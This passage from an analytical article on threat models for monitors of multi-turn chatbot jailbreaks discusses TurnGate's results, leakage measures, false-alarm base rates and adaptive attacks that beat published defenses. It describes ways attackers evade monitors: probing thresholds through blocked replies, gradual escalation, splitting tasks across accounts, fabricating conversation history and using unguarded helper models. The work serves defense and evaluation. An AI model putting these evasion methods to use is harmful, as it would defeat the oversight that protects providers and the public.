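For each harmful goal, they ran CKA, an automated attacker that several of the same researchers had built earlier. CKA tries different lines of questioning, uses the target model's answers to choose the next question, and backtracks from dead ends. After each answer, a language model judged whether the conversation now contained enough to achieve the goal. If it did, the run stopped and that turn became t*. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked that the conversation was sufficient at t* and insufficient one turn earlier.

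The harmless goals went through a similar process, with t* set to infinity. The resulting conversations are deliberately difficult for a monitor because they share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones. In one, a user asks about the sociology of cross-border drug trafficking, and three existing monitors each blocked it at a different turn.

The Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) contains 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations, with 20 for each goal. Shen and colleagues kept all conversations for the same goal in the same data split, so that a monitor could not do well on the test by remembering goals from training.

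### TurnGate's results

TurnGate, the monitor trained on this data, is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It first learned to imitate the correct decision at each turn. It was then trained further with reinforcement learning, adjusting its behavior to earn more reward under a scheme based on the stopping objective.

On the test conversations, TurnGate let 83.4 percent of the harmless dialogues run to the end. It blocked 41.4 percent of the harmful ones at the closure turn and 40.9 percent too early, and it missed 17.7 percent. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, let through 99.8 percent of the harmless dialogues and the same share of the harmful ones. A version of Qwen3-4B trained only on whole-conversation labels missed 8.9 percent of the harmful dialogues, but it blocked 62.9 percent too early and interrupted almost four in ten harmless ones.

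Reinforcement learning cut TurnGate's misses by about 20 percentage points, of which 7 became exact blocks and 13 became early ones. Shen and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate timing, but their figures support this only in part, because TurnGate mostly learned to stop more attacks, often earlier than necessary.

The results are also weaker evidence for reading the responses than the theory might suggest. With GPT-5.2 as the underlying model, a monitor that read only the user's messages missed 41.2 percent of harmful dialogues, while one that also read the responses missed 78.7 percent. The second let more harmless dialogues through (82.6 percent against 64.8) but had a lower overall score. Neither was trained on closure turns. TurnGate read the responses and had this training, but the main comparison includes no monitor with the same training that read only the user's messages,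 so it can't separate the two effects. One of the paper's illustrations has a similar weakness, because the attack it shows ends with a question that explicitly asks for help with a phishing website.

Fixed test conversations are easier to defend against than a live attacker, who can respond to a block by trying something else. Shen and colleagues therefore also let CKA attack a model that TurnGate was guarding. CKA succeeded on 26 percent of the held-out goals with one round of five attempts, and on just under 68 percent with five rounds, or 25 attempts. With the same number of attempts, the best comparison monitor they describe allowed about 77 percent, and Qwen Guard, another general safety classifier, was close to useless.

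TurnGate also missed many more harmful dialogues on unfamiliar subjects. When trained only on chemistry, it missed 50.3 percent of harmful cybersecurity dialogues, compared with 20.8 percent when trained on cybersecurity. When trained only on cybersecurity, it missed 41.2 percent of harmful chemistry dialogues, compared with 11.8 percent when trained on chemistry. Shen and colleagues call the decline moderate, and TurnGate still had the best overall score among the monitors they compared on the unfamiliar subject. Even so, a provider that wanted to cover a new kind of harm would be wise to collect labeled conversations for it.

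### Harm as leaked information

The closure turn divides a conversation into a safe part and an unsafe part. Glukhov and colleagues had earlier proposed a measure without such a division. They distinguish a "security adversary", who wants the model to produce a prohibited output, from an "inferential adversary", who wants to learn something and doesn't care whether any single answer looks harmful. They measure the second attacker's success by how far the conversation changes his beliefs. If p₀ is his confidence in the correct answer to a dangerous question before the conversation and p₁ his confidence afterward, then

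leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

An attacker who guesses among four options starts with a 0.25 chance of being right. If the conversation raises that chance to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.15, using natural logarithms. If the attacker starts at 0.8 and reaches 0.9, the leakage is only about 0.11. The formula includes the first factor, p₁, because with a ratio alone, a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would score the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the first attacker still knows almost nothing.

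Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A small attacker model split each question into innocent-looking parts, asked a larger model to answer them, and combined the answers. Llama Guard filtered both the questions and the answers. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, average leakage on biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, an automated jailbreak that repeatedly rewords its request. The split questions triggered the filter about 0.3 times per attack, compared with 1.2 for PAIR. On chemistry questions, leakage was 0.48 with Mistral-7B and 0.32 with PAIR, a difference too small to rule out chance.

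A defense against such an attacker has to limit the total leakage over all his questions. Glukhov and colleagues call this requirement information censorship. The expected leakage from k questions must stay below a bound ε, for any questions the attacker asks and any starting beliefs within a stated range. They describe a simple mechanism that meets the bound by returning the model's real answer with some probability and an empty answer otherwise.

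The mechanism makes the model less useful to honest users. Suppose the worst single answer could leak 1 unit, the provider tolerates 0.5 units over ten questions, and leakage from separate answers adds up. Each answer may then leak 0.05 units on average, so the mechanism can return a real answer only 5 percent of the time, even to honest users who ask the same questions. Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general limit for any mechanism that satisfies the bound. Such a mechanism can remain very useful to people who want to learn about a subject far enough from the dangerous one, but it must be much less useful to those whose questions are close to the attacker's.

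Nobody could run a popular chatbot on these terms, and the proof assumes a worst case that may be rare. But the leakage measure exposes a weakness in the closure turn. Under the stopping objective, a monitor that lets through three of the fraudster's four pieces and blocks the last counts as a complete success. The leakage measure counts those three pieces, as it should if he can get the fourth from a search engine, another model or a second account. The closure turn is easier to build into a product because the monitor makes a decision at each turn, while the leakage measure is better suited to checking afterward what an attacker gained.

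### Sufficient for whom?

The same four answers can be more than enough for one fraudster and too little for another. A fraudster who writes well needs only the supplier's letter about the change of bank, which he has after the second answer. For him t* = 2, and a monitor that blocks at turn 4 scores −1 instead of +1. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the closure turn may depend on the attacker's prior knowledge and the choice of judge, and describe their labels as estimates.

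This objection shows that the definition is incomplete rather than wrong, because "a capable actor" could mean a bright student or a professional chemist. A threat model can fix the meaning by describing a reference attacker, for example a person with a general education, a search engine and no laboratory experience. Two labelers can then judge sufficiency by the same standard. Assuming a more knowledgeable attacker moves the closure turn earlier, which protects against more people but means the monitor must block on less evidence.

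At the extreme, an expert may lack only one fact. His closure turn is the first turn, and his question may be one that any student in the field would ask. A monitor that reads the conversation cannot stop him without also stopping the students. A provider that worries about such experts has to restrict who can use the model for that subject, or admit that its defense does not cover them.

The second objection is that a language model decides what is sufficient. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the labels, but two models can make the same mistake about what a crime requires, and their agreement doesn't show that a person could carry out the plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged whether attacks succeeded in the evaluation, so an error it made in both roles would not show up as a discrepancy. The error rate of judges is a matter of test design, but labels that mark the wrong turn also distort the objective.

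Labeling the closure turn one turn late distorts the score more than labeling it one turn early. Suppose the monitor blocks at turn 4 and scores +1 because the label is t* = 4. If the true closure turn was 5, the correct score under the linear variant was −0.1, since the block came slightly early and did little damage. If the true closure turn was 3, the correct score was −1, because the attacker already had what he needed. A label that is one turn late can therefore hide a complete failure. For grave harms, subject experts should check at least a sample of the labels, and in doubtful cases the earlier turn is the safer label.

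### The false-alarm rate as part of the requirement

A monitor could prevent every closure by blocking every conversation at the first turn, so the requirement must also limit false alarms. That limit has to be strict because when malicious conversations are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most flags wrong.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about programs that detect break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. Suppose a chatbot service has the same proportion, 20 malicious conversations in a million, and its monitor detects 90 percent of them while flagging 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Then

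- correct flags: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- false flags: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of flags that are correct: 18 / 1,018 ≈ 1.8 percent

Better detection barely helps, because even if the monitor caught all 20, still only about 2 percent of its flags would be correct. At 90 percent detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 55,000 for half the flags to be correct. Axelsson considered even that standard lenient, since studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. His figure of 20 in a million is an illustration, and the true rate for a chatbot could be higher or lower.

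TurnGate blocked 16.6 percent of the harmless test dialogues, which were unusually hard to tell from attacks. Suppose only one conversation in a hundred on a real service resembled these dialogues, and TurnGate blocked no other harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would still block about 1,660 harmless ones, along with 16 of the 20 malicious ones.

The requirement must also specify whether the rate applies to turns or to conversations. A monitor that checks every response can make an error on each one. If it wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 2 percent of harmless 20-turn conversations. This is 20 times the rate in the calculation above, and the interruptions mostly affect people who use the service for long tasks.

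The stopping objective can be used to judge whether a given rate is tolerable. With every reward and cost set to 1, each correct block at the closure turn raises the total by 2 points, because it turns a −1 into a +1. Each false alarm lowers the total by 2. The monitor with 18 correct flags and 1,000 false ones would gain 36 points and lose about 2,000, so the provider would do better to switch it off. It becomes worthwhile only if the cost assigned to a miss is at least about 110 times the cost assigned to a false alarm. Few people would dispute that ratio for help with a biological weapon, but many would dispute it for help with a fraudulent invoice.

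The harm a false alarm does depends on how the provider responds to a flag. A monitor with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate makes a thousand mistakes in a million conversations. That rate may be good enough if a flag only triggers a closer look, as in Anthropic's two-stage design, because each mistake does little harm. If a flag ends the conversation, a thousand people lose their work. If it closes the account, they lose the service, and the same rate may be unacceptable.

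## Stating what the attacker knows about the defense

An attacker can learn about a defense from the requests it blocks. If a fraudster asks a chatbot for a letter about a change of bank and it refuses, he learns that something in the request set off a safeguard, and he can try a milder version. A threat model must therefore state what the attacker knows about the defense at the start and what he can learn while using the service.

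### The limits of "black box" and "white box"

Many papers describe the attacker's knowledge only as white-box (complete) or black-box (queries alone). The labels come from research on single classifiers, but a guarded chatbot has at least two components, the model and its monitor. Neither label fits when a company protects a secret model with Llama Guard, which anyone can download and study, or an open model with a secret filter.

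The term "black box" covers attackers with different levels of access. Zhang and colleagues use it for an attacker who sees only the model's text, and not its parameters, safety classifiers or system prompt (the provider's standing instructions). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also applies it to an attacker who receives the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. That attacker may be able to tell when a change of wording has brought the model closer to answering, even if it still refuses.

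Listing each thing the attacker knows separately avoids this confusion. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* proposed such a list for image classifiers. Its items included the architecture, the weights, the training data and the type of output a query returns. A runtime defense for a chatbot needs a somewhat different list.

| Item | Why it matters to an attacker | How an outsider might learn it |
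|---|---|---|
| The model's identity and weights | With a copy of the model, he can rehearse where the provider can't observe him | Product pages; downloads, if the model is open |
| The system prompt | It shows what role and limits the provider has set | Publication or leaks |
| That a monitor exists | He knows that persuading the model is not enough | Company announcements; blocks that look unlike the model's own refusals |
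| The monitor's policy | It shows which subjects the monitor covers and which it ignores | Published rules, such as Anthropic's four categories of cyber request |
| The monitor's training data | He could train a similar monitor | Published datasets |
| The threshold | It determines how suspicious a request can look and still pass | Repeated attempts |
| The notice to a blocked user | It may reveal what stopped him, and why | Any block |

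An attacker may be able to get something that the threat model assumes he lacks. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present STREAM, a monitor that reads the conversation and attaches a warning to suspicious messages before the model answers them. They assume that the attacker sees his prompts and the model's responses but has no access to the defense. However, they published the training data and named the small open model they trained on it, so anyone who read the paper could build a close copy.

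With STREAM in place, the average success rate of three automated multi-turn attacks on GPT-4.1 fell from 83.3 to 40.7 percent. Crescendo, an automated form of gradual escalation, fell from 88 to 18 percent, and ActorAttack fell from 62 to 14, but X-Teaming still succeeded 90 percent of the time. These figures apply to attackers who have not studied STREAM, and an attacker with a copy of it to practice on might do better.

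### What an attacker learns from the replies

An attacker who starts with none of the items on the list can acquire some of them by using the service. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the attacker chooses each message based on earlier replies and can carry what he learns in one conversation into others. *D-Judge* (2026) attributes the success of multi-turn attacks partly to this feedback, and not only to their splitting a harmful goal into innocent-looking parts. Its defense rewrites the model's answers without changing their meaning, to mislead automated attackers that score each answer to decide what to ask next.

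An attacker can learn about a monitor through repeated requests even if each reply reveals very little. A reply that reveals only whether the monitor blocked a request carries at most one bit of information, so k replies can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities. Ten replies could in principle locate a threshold among about 1,000 possible positions, if each reply ruled out half of the remaining positions. A real search would usually take much longer, because requests can't be ordered on a single scale and a monitor's decision on a message may depend on the earlier conversation.

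Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can still evade a defense with only one bit of information per query. The automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* used only whether a classifier had flagged each interaction, and it evaded some of the strongest safeguards in commercial use. The team withheld important details of the method and informed the two affected companies at least six weeks before publication. Both companies reproduced the attack and began working on mitigations.

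Providers can limit what they reveal about a defense. A generic refusal reveals less than a notice naming the forbidden category, and a silent flag for later review reveals nothing at the time. But an honest user who gets no explanation can't correct their request and may not know they have anything to appeal. A threat model should therefore describe the notice the real service gives, not the one that would best suit the defense. For multi-turn tests, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting whether the attacker observes hidden policy signals and whether the conversation resets after each trial.

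### Kerckhoffs's principle

Since attackers can learn so much about a defense, a cautious designer may prefer to assume that they already know how it works. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle to machine learning and consider it unreasonable to expect a defense's algorithm to stay secret, even if the attacker has only black-box access. A defense that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse is not true.

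Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a small secret on two conditions. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. New random numbers that the system draws for each query meet both conditions. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the output with the expected one.

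In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy protected a classifier by transforming its input with a secret key. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can observe the classifier's output for any input, but lacks the key.

It is harder to find a good secret key in a conversation monitor than in a cipher. The provider can change the monitor's threshold quickly, but an attacker can estimate it from which requests get through. The policy is hard to replace because it follows from the harms the provider wants to prevent. A random choice of conversations for extra checks would be a better secret. If the provider sent one conversation in ten, chosen at random, to a stricter monitor, an attacker could know about the arrangement without knowing whether it applied to their conversation. However,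 an attack that beat only the ordinary monitor would still get through nine times in ten.

### Monitors that the provider can change or hide

The case against applying Kerckhoffs's principle strictly is that a provider runs the monitor on its own servers, where outsiders can't inspect it and the provider can change it at will. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) contrasts the computer experts' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime warning that "loose lips sink ships", and concludes that each is right under different conditions.

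Secrecy works best against the first attack and much less well if attackers can easily probe a defense many times, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. A public chatbot is similar, unless the provider makes probing difficult by limiting attempts or closing accounts. But Swire found that disclosure is most useful when many separate organizations have to learn about a defense and install it, and a provider that runs its own monitor can install a fix without telling anyone. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights another of his exceptions, that secrecy helps surveillance a great deal. By the same logic, silent review of accounts may catch people who would have behaved differently had they known about it.

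Changing the monitor quickly is less helpful if each change stops only one attack. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who discovers attacks by random sampling and repairs each one as it turns up. If k of N possible attacks remain, the expected wait for the next discovery is N/k samples. With N = 100, finding the first attack takes one sample, finding the last takes 100 on average, and finding all of them takes

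100/100 + 100/99 + … + 100/1 ≈ 519 samples.

The model also allows one repair to stop a whole family of attacks that exploit the same weakness. If the 100 attacks formed ten separate families of equal size, and finding one attack were enough to repair the weakness behind its family, the defender would need only about 29 samples. Both figures are optimistic for the defender because they assume a fixed set of equally likely attacks.

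Software repair offers some evidence on whether to hide changes to a defense. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing vulnerable programs. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the source code. In one round that the researchers reviewed, a repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found a way around the repair. The rounds were not independent trials, and the results don't show how the attacker would have done without seeing the repairs. A chatbot's users normally wouldn't see changes to its defenses, which is a good reason to keep the details of a monitor private.

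A provider can keep a monitor's details private and still test it against people who know them. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defense in the system. Secrecy is then an extra obstacle for real attackers, and the security claim does not depend on it.

### The threat model of a gradient-based detector

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, wrote a threat model that denies the attacker two specific items. They studied GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe pairs a prompt with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and computes the gradient, which indicates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more or less likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe compares each new gradient with the average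 for a set of known unsafe prompts:

S(x) = cos(gradient for x, average unsafe gradient)

A higher score means the two directions are closer and the prompt is more suspicious. For conversations, Sheta and colleagues scored every run of W consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They wanted the detector to act before the model wrote anything harmful, so it never reads the model's responses.

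Sheta and colleagues assume an attacker who uses a chat interface and spreads his harmful aim over several turns. He knows that a detector may be present but does not know its threshold or its reference direction (the average unsafe gradient). They do not claim robustness against an attacker who optimizes his messages directly against the detector's score. They note that such an attacker would also have to keep the conversation coherent and still obtain a harmful answer.

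The threat model does not specify whether the attacker has the model's weights, the system prompt or the prompts behind the reference direction. The weights matter most, because the main test model, Llama 3.1 8B, is free to download. The reference direction is a poor secret by the standard of Carlini and colleagues. GradSafe works only if different unsafe prompts produce similar gradients, so an attacker with the weights could probably approximate the direction from his own prompts. Replacing it wouldn't help much, since a new direction would have to point roughly the same way.

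The experiments used 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 149 successful ones produced by Crescendo. Most comparisons set these against 2,000 WildChat conversations, matched in length to the human-written attacks. An earlier test used 183 harmless conversations that a language model wrote about topics such as cooking and travel. The table gives the AUC, the chance that an attack scores higher than a harmless conversation.

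| Model | Attacks | Harmless conversations | W = 1 | W = 3 | All messages together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written | Synthetic | not reported | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written | WildChat | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo | WildChat | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Human-written | WildChat | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The detector looked nearly perfect on synthetic conversations but performed much worse on those from real users. The same threshold flagged 8.7 percent of the synthetic conversations and 90.9 percent of the WildChat ones. Even the best setting, which scored one message at a time, caught only about half of the human-written attacks at a false positive rate of 10 percent.

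More context made the detector worse on Llama. Sheta and colleagues think harmless messages dilute the signal from the few suspicious ones, but this can't be a general rule, because on Qwen the detector did best with all the messages together. They also tried three adjustments to the scoring, but none beat the basic method with W = 3.

Crescendo defeated the detector without using any information about it, so keeping the direction and the threshold secret gave no protection. With W = 3, Crescendo conversations usually scored lower than those of ordinary users. The Crescendo conversations used neutral, formal language, and the harmful content usually appeared in the model's responses, which the detector did not read. Llama Guard, restricted to the same user messages, did even worse, with an AUC of 0.15. The attacks in these tests were weaker than the threat model allows, since none of them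 used the knowledge that a detector might be present.

### Static and adaptive tests

Static tests use attacks that were fixed before being run against the defense. Carlini and colleagues consider surviving these attacks necessary but of very limited value as evidence. They see no justification for assuming that an attacker is unaware of the defense, and call resisting such an attacker a bare minimum. Adaptive tests use the attacks someone would try after studying the defense.

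The word "adaptive" is ambiguous when applied to multi-turn attacks. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses it for Crescendo and ActorAttack, which adjust their questions to the target's replies. An attack can do this and still be generic with respect to the defense if nobody has redesigned it to beat that particular monitor.

Nasr and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by attacking 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defense, they chose the method they thought most likely to work from four families: gradient-based optimization, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testing. They gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

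| Type of defense | Defenses | Result of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% success for each |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Information hidden from the attacker | MELON, Data Sentinel | 76% to 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

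Some of these defenses had done well on static tests. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on a standard set of attacks, but the adaptive attack reached 96 percent in the same setting. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. On a selected subset of defenses and scenarios, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while in every case at least one participant succeeded.

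The results for MELON are a rare measurement of how much it helps to hide a defense's design from attackers. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute task and checks whether it takes the same actions. Automated search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any knowledge of this design and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge. Hiding the design therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, at least on the one model tested.

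These figures don't apply directly to monitors of multi-turn misuse. Ten of the 12 defenses mainly address prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as an email. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks by the user. The automated attacker also received the detectors' confidence scores, which a chatbot's users would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages across defenses, because the tests differed.

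A supporter of static tests could argue that most attackers are not researchers with large computing budgets. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. A provider that worries mainly about novices might then reasonably test against techniques from public forums. However, new techniques keep appearing there, so a static test soon goes out of date and the provider has to repeat it with new attacks.

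### Later defenses under adaptive attack

Many later papers accept the criticism but act on it to different degrees. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only for adversaries who know the defense, with a stated exception for one defense that the researchers could not attack adaptively within their budget. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which protects a model by rewriting prompts, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the defense, those who know that one exists, and those who know its exact rule. It tests only unaware attackers and claims no robustness against those who know the rule, so its claim is weak but clearly limited.

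Claims of adaptive testing can also be hard to check. The JBShield paper reported that no adaptive attack succeeded against its detector, which examines a model's internal activations. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), the original paper did not describe the adaptive attack in detail, and the code was not released. In the new tests, a standard optimization attack also failed, but an attack designed around the detector's two scores evaded it.

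Knowing about a defense does not always make an attack stronger. *RATION* (2026) tested its defense, which controls what AI agents may do, against a fixed attack that a person had written with the defense's design in mind. This attack succeeded less often than the standard static one, though some attacks that used feedback from repeated runs did succeed. The paper did not test the competing defenses against attacks designed for them, so they may be more vulnerable than the comparison suggests.

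Adaptive tests also vary in how much effort the attacker makes. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reran its attack procedure against the finished version of SkillSonar, a guard for AI agents, with three rounds of refinement. Compared with an unguarded agent, the success rate fell from 43.3 to 8.3 percent for attacks on privacy and data flow, but only from 53.3 to 43.3 percent for the most difficult category. *SpanGuard* (2026) used search attacks modeled on those of Nasr and colleagues and reports high resistance to them. Both defenses protect agents from malicious content, so neither test shows how well a monitor would work when the user is the attacker.

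The most robust results come from defenses that restrict actions instead of judging text. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), no adaptive attacker could authorize a forbidden action, even with an insider's knowledge of the system. The part of the defense that relied on the model's handling of text weakened, but only modestly. A system can enforce a rule about who may send a payment without understanding the conversation. Blocking a fraudster's letter requires judging what it says, because the text itself is the harmful product.

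## Stating what the attacker can do and spend

A threat model has to state what the attacker can do in a conversation and how much he can spend on the whole attack, as well as what he knows about the monitor. Even full knowledge of the monitor helps him little if he can send only one message, and with ten thousand tries he may get through without knowing anything about it.

### The interaction loop

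Li and colleagues describe every multi-turn jailbreak as the same loop, in which an attacker with a harmful goal g has at most N turns. In simplified notation, turn t has five steps:

1. Strategy: the attacker chooses a strategy sₜ, based on his previous strategy sₜ₋₁ and the history hₜ₋₁ of the conversation so far.
2. Query: he writes a message qₜ that fits the goal, the strategy and the history.
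3. Response: the model answers with rₜ, based on qₜ and hₜ₋₁.
4. Updated history: hₜ is hₜ₋₁ with the pair (qₜ, rₜ) added.
5. Stop: if the judge's score for the output reaches the threshold τ, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the loop repeats until turn N.

An attacker can also run several conversations at once. Each turn uses one query per conversation, so ten turns in each of five conversations use 50 queries in total. A paper that reports only the ten-turn limit makes this attacker look much more restricted than he is.

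The last step, in which the judge ends the test attack as soon as an answer is good enough, gives the attacker help that he may not have in reality. A real attacker has to recognize success himself. A fraudster can tell whether a letter would fool an accounts department, but a novice who asks about a pathogen may discard a correct answer or trust a wrong one. A test that stops automatically therefore tends to overstate what novices could achieve.

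### Four ways to organize an attack

Li and colleagues reviewed 45 published attacks and found four ways of organizing a harmful aim within this loop. Many attacks combine several of them.

An attacker who escalates a dialogue uses the early turns to change how the model interprets the later ones. He may move gradually from harmless requests to harmful ones, as Crescendo does, or build a context in which the last request seems legitimate. Li and colleagues also put decomposition in this category if it stays within one conversation, so the category includes the fraudster's four requests to the chatbot.

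Refining a strategy means keeping the goal fixed and changing the approach. The simplest version follows a schedule written in advance, which takes little compute and is easy to repeat but can't recover if the model refuses. Other attacks score each response and let an algorithm choose what to try next, or use a second language model to work out why the last attempt failed.

In a branching attack, the attacker runs several versions of a conversation, continues the promising ones and drops the rest. Tempest does this automatically and uses partly helpful answers in one branch to guide the others. Sending many unrelated prompts is not branching, because nothing learned from one prompt affects the next.

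The fourth way is to split the task across separate conversations. Each conversation contains only a harmless-looking piece, and the attacker combines the answers elsewhere. The fraudster would do this by hand if he sent each of his four requests from a different account. In some automated versions, one language model divides the task, others obtain the answers, and another puts them together.

Two reviewers working independently gave the same labels to 40 of the 45 attacks. They disagreed mostly about whether an attack revised its strategy while running or only during preparation, and whether its parallel branches were coordinated. A threat model should specify both, because they determine what the attacker needs. Revising strategy during an attack requires live access to the target, while an attacker who prepares everything beforehand can practice on another model. Li and colleagues ran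 experiments only on the first two categories, so their account of branching and splitting is based on analysis of the published methods.

### What the interface allows

Two papers can allow the attacker twenty turns and still describe very different attackers, because an attacker can do more with a turn on some interfaces than on others.

Many chat applications let users edit an earlier message and continue from that point. An attacker who can rewind like this can remove a refusal from the history, so it no longer affects the model's replies. Rewinding also saves queries. Suppose an attack has four preparatory messages and the attacker wants to try three versions of the fifth. With rewinding, this takes 4 + 3 = 7 queries. Without it, he has to start over for each version, which takes 3 × 5 = 15 queries, and the model may answer the preparatory messages differently each time.

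An attacker may also be able to fabricate earlier turns of the conversation. Programs that use a model through an application programming interface (API) often send the whole conversation with each request, including the model's supposed earlier answers. In FAR.AI's tests, described in full in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), attacks could include fabricated turns in which the model appeared to have complied already, as well as a system prompt written by the attacker. A consumer application that stores the conversation on the provider's servers normally allows neither.

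An output check inspects the answers the model gives, but not the ones an attacker invents and adds to the conversation history. A monitor that reads the submitted history may also mistake the attacker's text for the model's. Li and colleagues exclude single prompts that contain an invented dialogue from their definition of a multi-turn jailbreak, since no real interaction took place. A provider that offers both an application and an API still has to defend against such prompts, and may need separate threat models for the application and the API.

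The attacker can be a person or a program. A person can notice an unexpected opening and improvise, while a program can send thousands of messages overnight. Many capable attackers use both. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) who asked a chatbot for help with a lethal mixture. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them detailed instructions. A threat model that describes the attacker only as "a human expert" would omit the automated part of this attack.

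Finally, the attacker may have a weaker model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that anyone who can download a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor. The weaker model can divide the attacker's task, write the messages, judge the answers and combine them. Timm and colleagues used such a model, a jailbroken version of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write many of the harmful requests for their tests.

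Since such models are easy to obtain, a threat model that assumes the attacker has no helper needs to justify that assumption. If the threat model allows a helper, anything the attacker could have learned from the helper alone does not count as misuse uplift.

### The attack budget

An attack budget limits the attacker's turns, attempts, accounts, money, time and expertise. Turns are the exchanges within one conversation, and the limit on attempts is how often the attacker can start again. A threat model has to define an attempt, because the term means a single message in some papers and a whole conversation in others. If an attempt is a conversation of ten turns, a hundred attempts allow the attacker a thousand messages.

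Attackers can partly substitute one resource for another. Someone with money can buy accounts and computing power or hire a specialist, and someone with time can search public forums for techniques. Time is a less reliable substitute because defenses change, and a slow attacker's jailbreak may stop working before he needs it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again, and also runs automated attacks on its own models throughout their deployment.

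The budget should also separate the cost of finding a jailbreak from the cost of using it. If an attacker spends $300 to find a universal jailbreak and uses it for 100 requests, the search costs him $3 per request. If he needs a new $300 jailbreak for every request, the same 100 requests cost him $30,000 in searches.

A provider worried about invoice fraud might state that the attacker has access to a consumer chat application, 20 accounts, 100 conversations of up to 20 turns, $500 and one month. The attacker could edit their own messages but could not fabricate the model's replies. They would write competently, know the techniques posted on public forums and have an unguarded open model for help. Another provider might choose different numbers, but testers could check a claim that a defense is secure against this attacker.

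### Retries, bans and new accounts

Bans show why attempts and accounts need separate limits. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 1 percent, and that the monitor flags 20 percent of the failed attempts. If the provider does nothing about the flags, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Now suppose that the provider closes the account at the first flag. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways: the attacker succeeds (1 percent), he fails and loses the account (0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8 percent), or he fails unnoticed and can try again. His chance of succeeding before he loses the account is

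0.01 / (0.01 + 0.198) ≈ 4.8 percent.

The ban has cut his chance to less than a tenth of what it was. If he opens 20 accounts and uses them one after another, however, his chance becomes

1 − (1 − 0.048)²⁰ ≈ 63 percent,

which is almost exactly where he started. An account lasts 1 / 0.208 ≈ 4.8 attempts on average, so 20 accounts provide about 96 attempts, nearly as many as the original 100.

In this example, bans force the attacker to replace accounts but do not make any single attempt less likely to succeed. He needs about 21 accounts on average for one success, which would cost $210 if each account were $10. A provider can raise that cost by making accounts harder to open or by flagging more failed attempts. If the monitor flagged 80 percent of failed attempts instead of 20 percent, he would need about 80 accounts.

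Banning at the first flag also harms honest users. If the monitor wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless requests, someone who makes 1,000 of them has a 63 percent chance of losing their account, the same as the attacker's chance of success.

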